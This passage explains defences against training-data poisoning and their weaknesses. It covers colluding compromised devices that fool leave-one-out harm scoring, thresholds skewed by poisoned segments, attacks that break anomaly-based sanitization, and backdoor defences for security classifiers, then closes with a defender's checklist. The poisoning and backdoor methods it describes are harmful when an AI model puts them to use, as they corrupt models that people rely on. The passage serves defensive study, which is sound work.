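Two compromised devices can defeat this test by working together. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated this with data points that have one feature, x, and belong to class 0 or class 1. Honest points tend to be in class 1 when x is above zero, so the correct boundary between the classes is at zero. Device A adds 40 points at x = 5 and device B adds 40 points at x = 2.5, all labeled 0. The model trained on all the data puts the boundary at 4.54.

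When the defender tests device A, the evaluation data excludes A's points but includes B's. The model trained with A's data classifies B's points as class 0, which matches their false labels, and has an accuracy of 89%. Without A's data, the boundary moves back towards zero, B's points count as mistakes, and accuracy falls to 78%. Device A has a harm score of −11, so it looks very helpful although it is poisoned.

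A similar trick can make an honest device look harmful. Device B places falsely labeled points just beyond the shifted boundary, where the current model's predictions don't match their labels. Removing an honest device pushes the boundary further from its true position and past B's points. The model then predicts the false labels, so its measured accuracy rises.

In both cases, B's points look like ordinary poison, and Baracaldo and colleagues report that their method detects B in the simulation. They recommend retesting the other devices, including those already removed, whenever one turns out to be poisoned. If a device changes from harmless to harmful after another is removed, that suggests collusion. The number of training runs grows with the square of the number of devices, so 100 devices could take around 5,000 runs instead of about 100. Testing the devices whose data lies closest to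 the shifted boundary first can reduce that number.

The share of poisoned data, as well as collusion, limits this version. In tests on handwritten digits, it improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25%, it did no better than using no defence, although another passage in the paper says that it still helps at that level. With trusted data, the group's calibrated method helped even when 70% of devices were compromised, but that experiment used a different attack.

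A defender could also set the threshold from the scores of the untrusted segments, assuming most are honest. Suppose 2 of 12 segments are poisoned and score 2.5 standard deviations above the rest. Their scores raise the mean and the standard deviation, so a threshold with k = 1 rises from 1.0 to about 1.8, and recall falls from 93% to about 75%. If six segments are poisoned, the threshold rises to about 2.9 and recall falls to about 35%.

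Other defences that learn what is normal from untrusted data have a similar weakness. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tested five anomaly detectors fitted to data that contained the poison. The attacks used coordinated poisoned examples to raise a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% with only 3% poisoned data. For instance, a detector that removes points far from their neighbours will keep a poisoned point if the attacker has put other poisoned points next to it.

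Some newer methods don't need a clean reference because they use knowledge of how an attack works. Severi and colleagues study security classifiers, such as malware detectors, where attackers can usually add poisoned files but can't choose their labels. The attackers therefore hide triggers in harmless files, and the triggers have to involve features that matter to the model. The defence groups the training data by such features, scores the groups over several rounds and isolates the suspicious ones. It reduced the success of backdoor attacks by up to 90%, with as much as 5% of the data poisoned. It requires training several models, but security models are often small. It may not work against attacks that break its assumptions, for example by changing labels.

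Severi and colleagues avoided relying on clean data because experts have to verify security data by hand. They also tested an existing defence that makes a network forget what it has learned and then retrains it on verified clean data. On a botnet traffic detector, clean data equal to 1% of the training set was not enough to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and 10% still did not stop it completely.

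A defender who can check only a few examples may benefit from looking for poisoned ones as well as clean ones. *SAGE* uses a very small verified set of both. In tests with seven attacks whose poisoned examples look the same as clean data, even a handful of verified poisoned examples helped substantially.

### A short checklist

1. Run the finished rule on clean segments that played no part in calibration, including some from every kind of source. With 20 such segments and k = 1, about three should fail. If the true false-positive rate is 16%, eight or more will fail less than 1% of the time, so that result means the threshold is probably too low.
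2. Check by hand the sources behind the highest clean scores, and score a few suspects separately on each trusted source's quiz examples.
3. Test the rule on a simulated broad attack that you did not use to choose k, and on a simulated backdoor. If it misses the backdoor, add a defence that doesn't rely on harm scores.
4. Rerun the clean trials after deleting segments, changing the model or quiz set, or adding a lot of training data.
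5. Record the share of segments flagged in each batch, and investigate falls as well as rises.
6. Keep the deleted data, so that you can retest honest sources and restore them.
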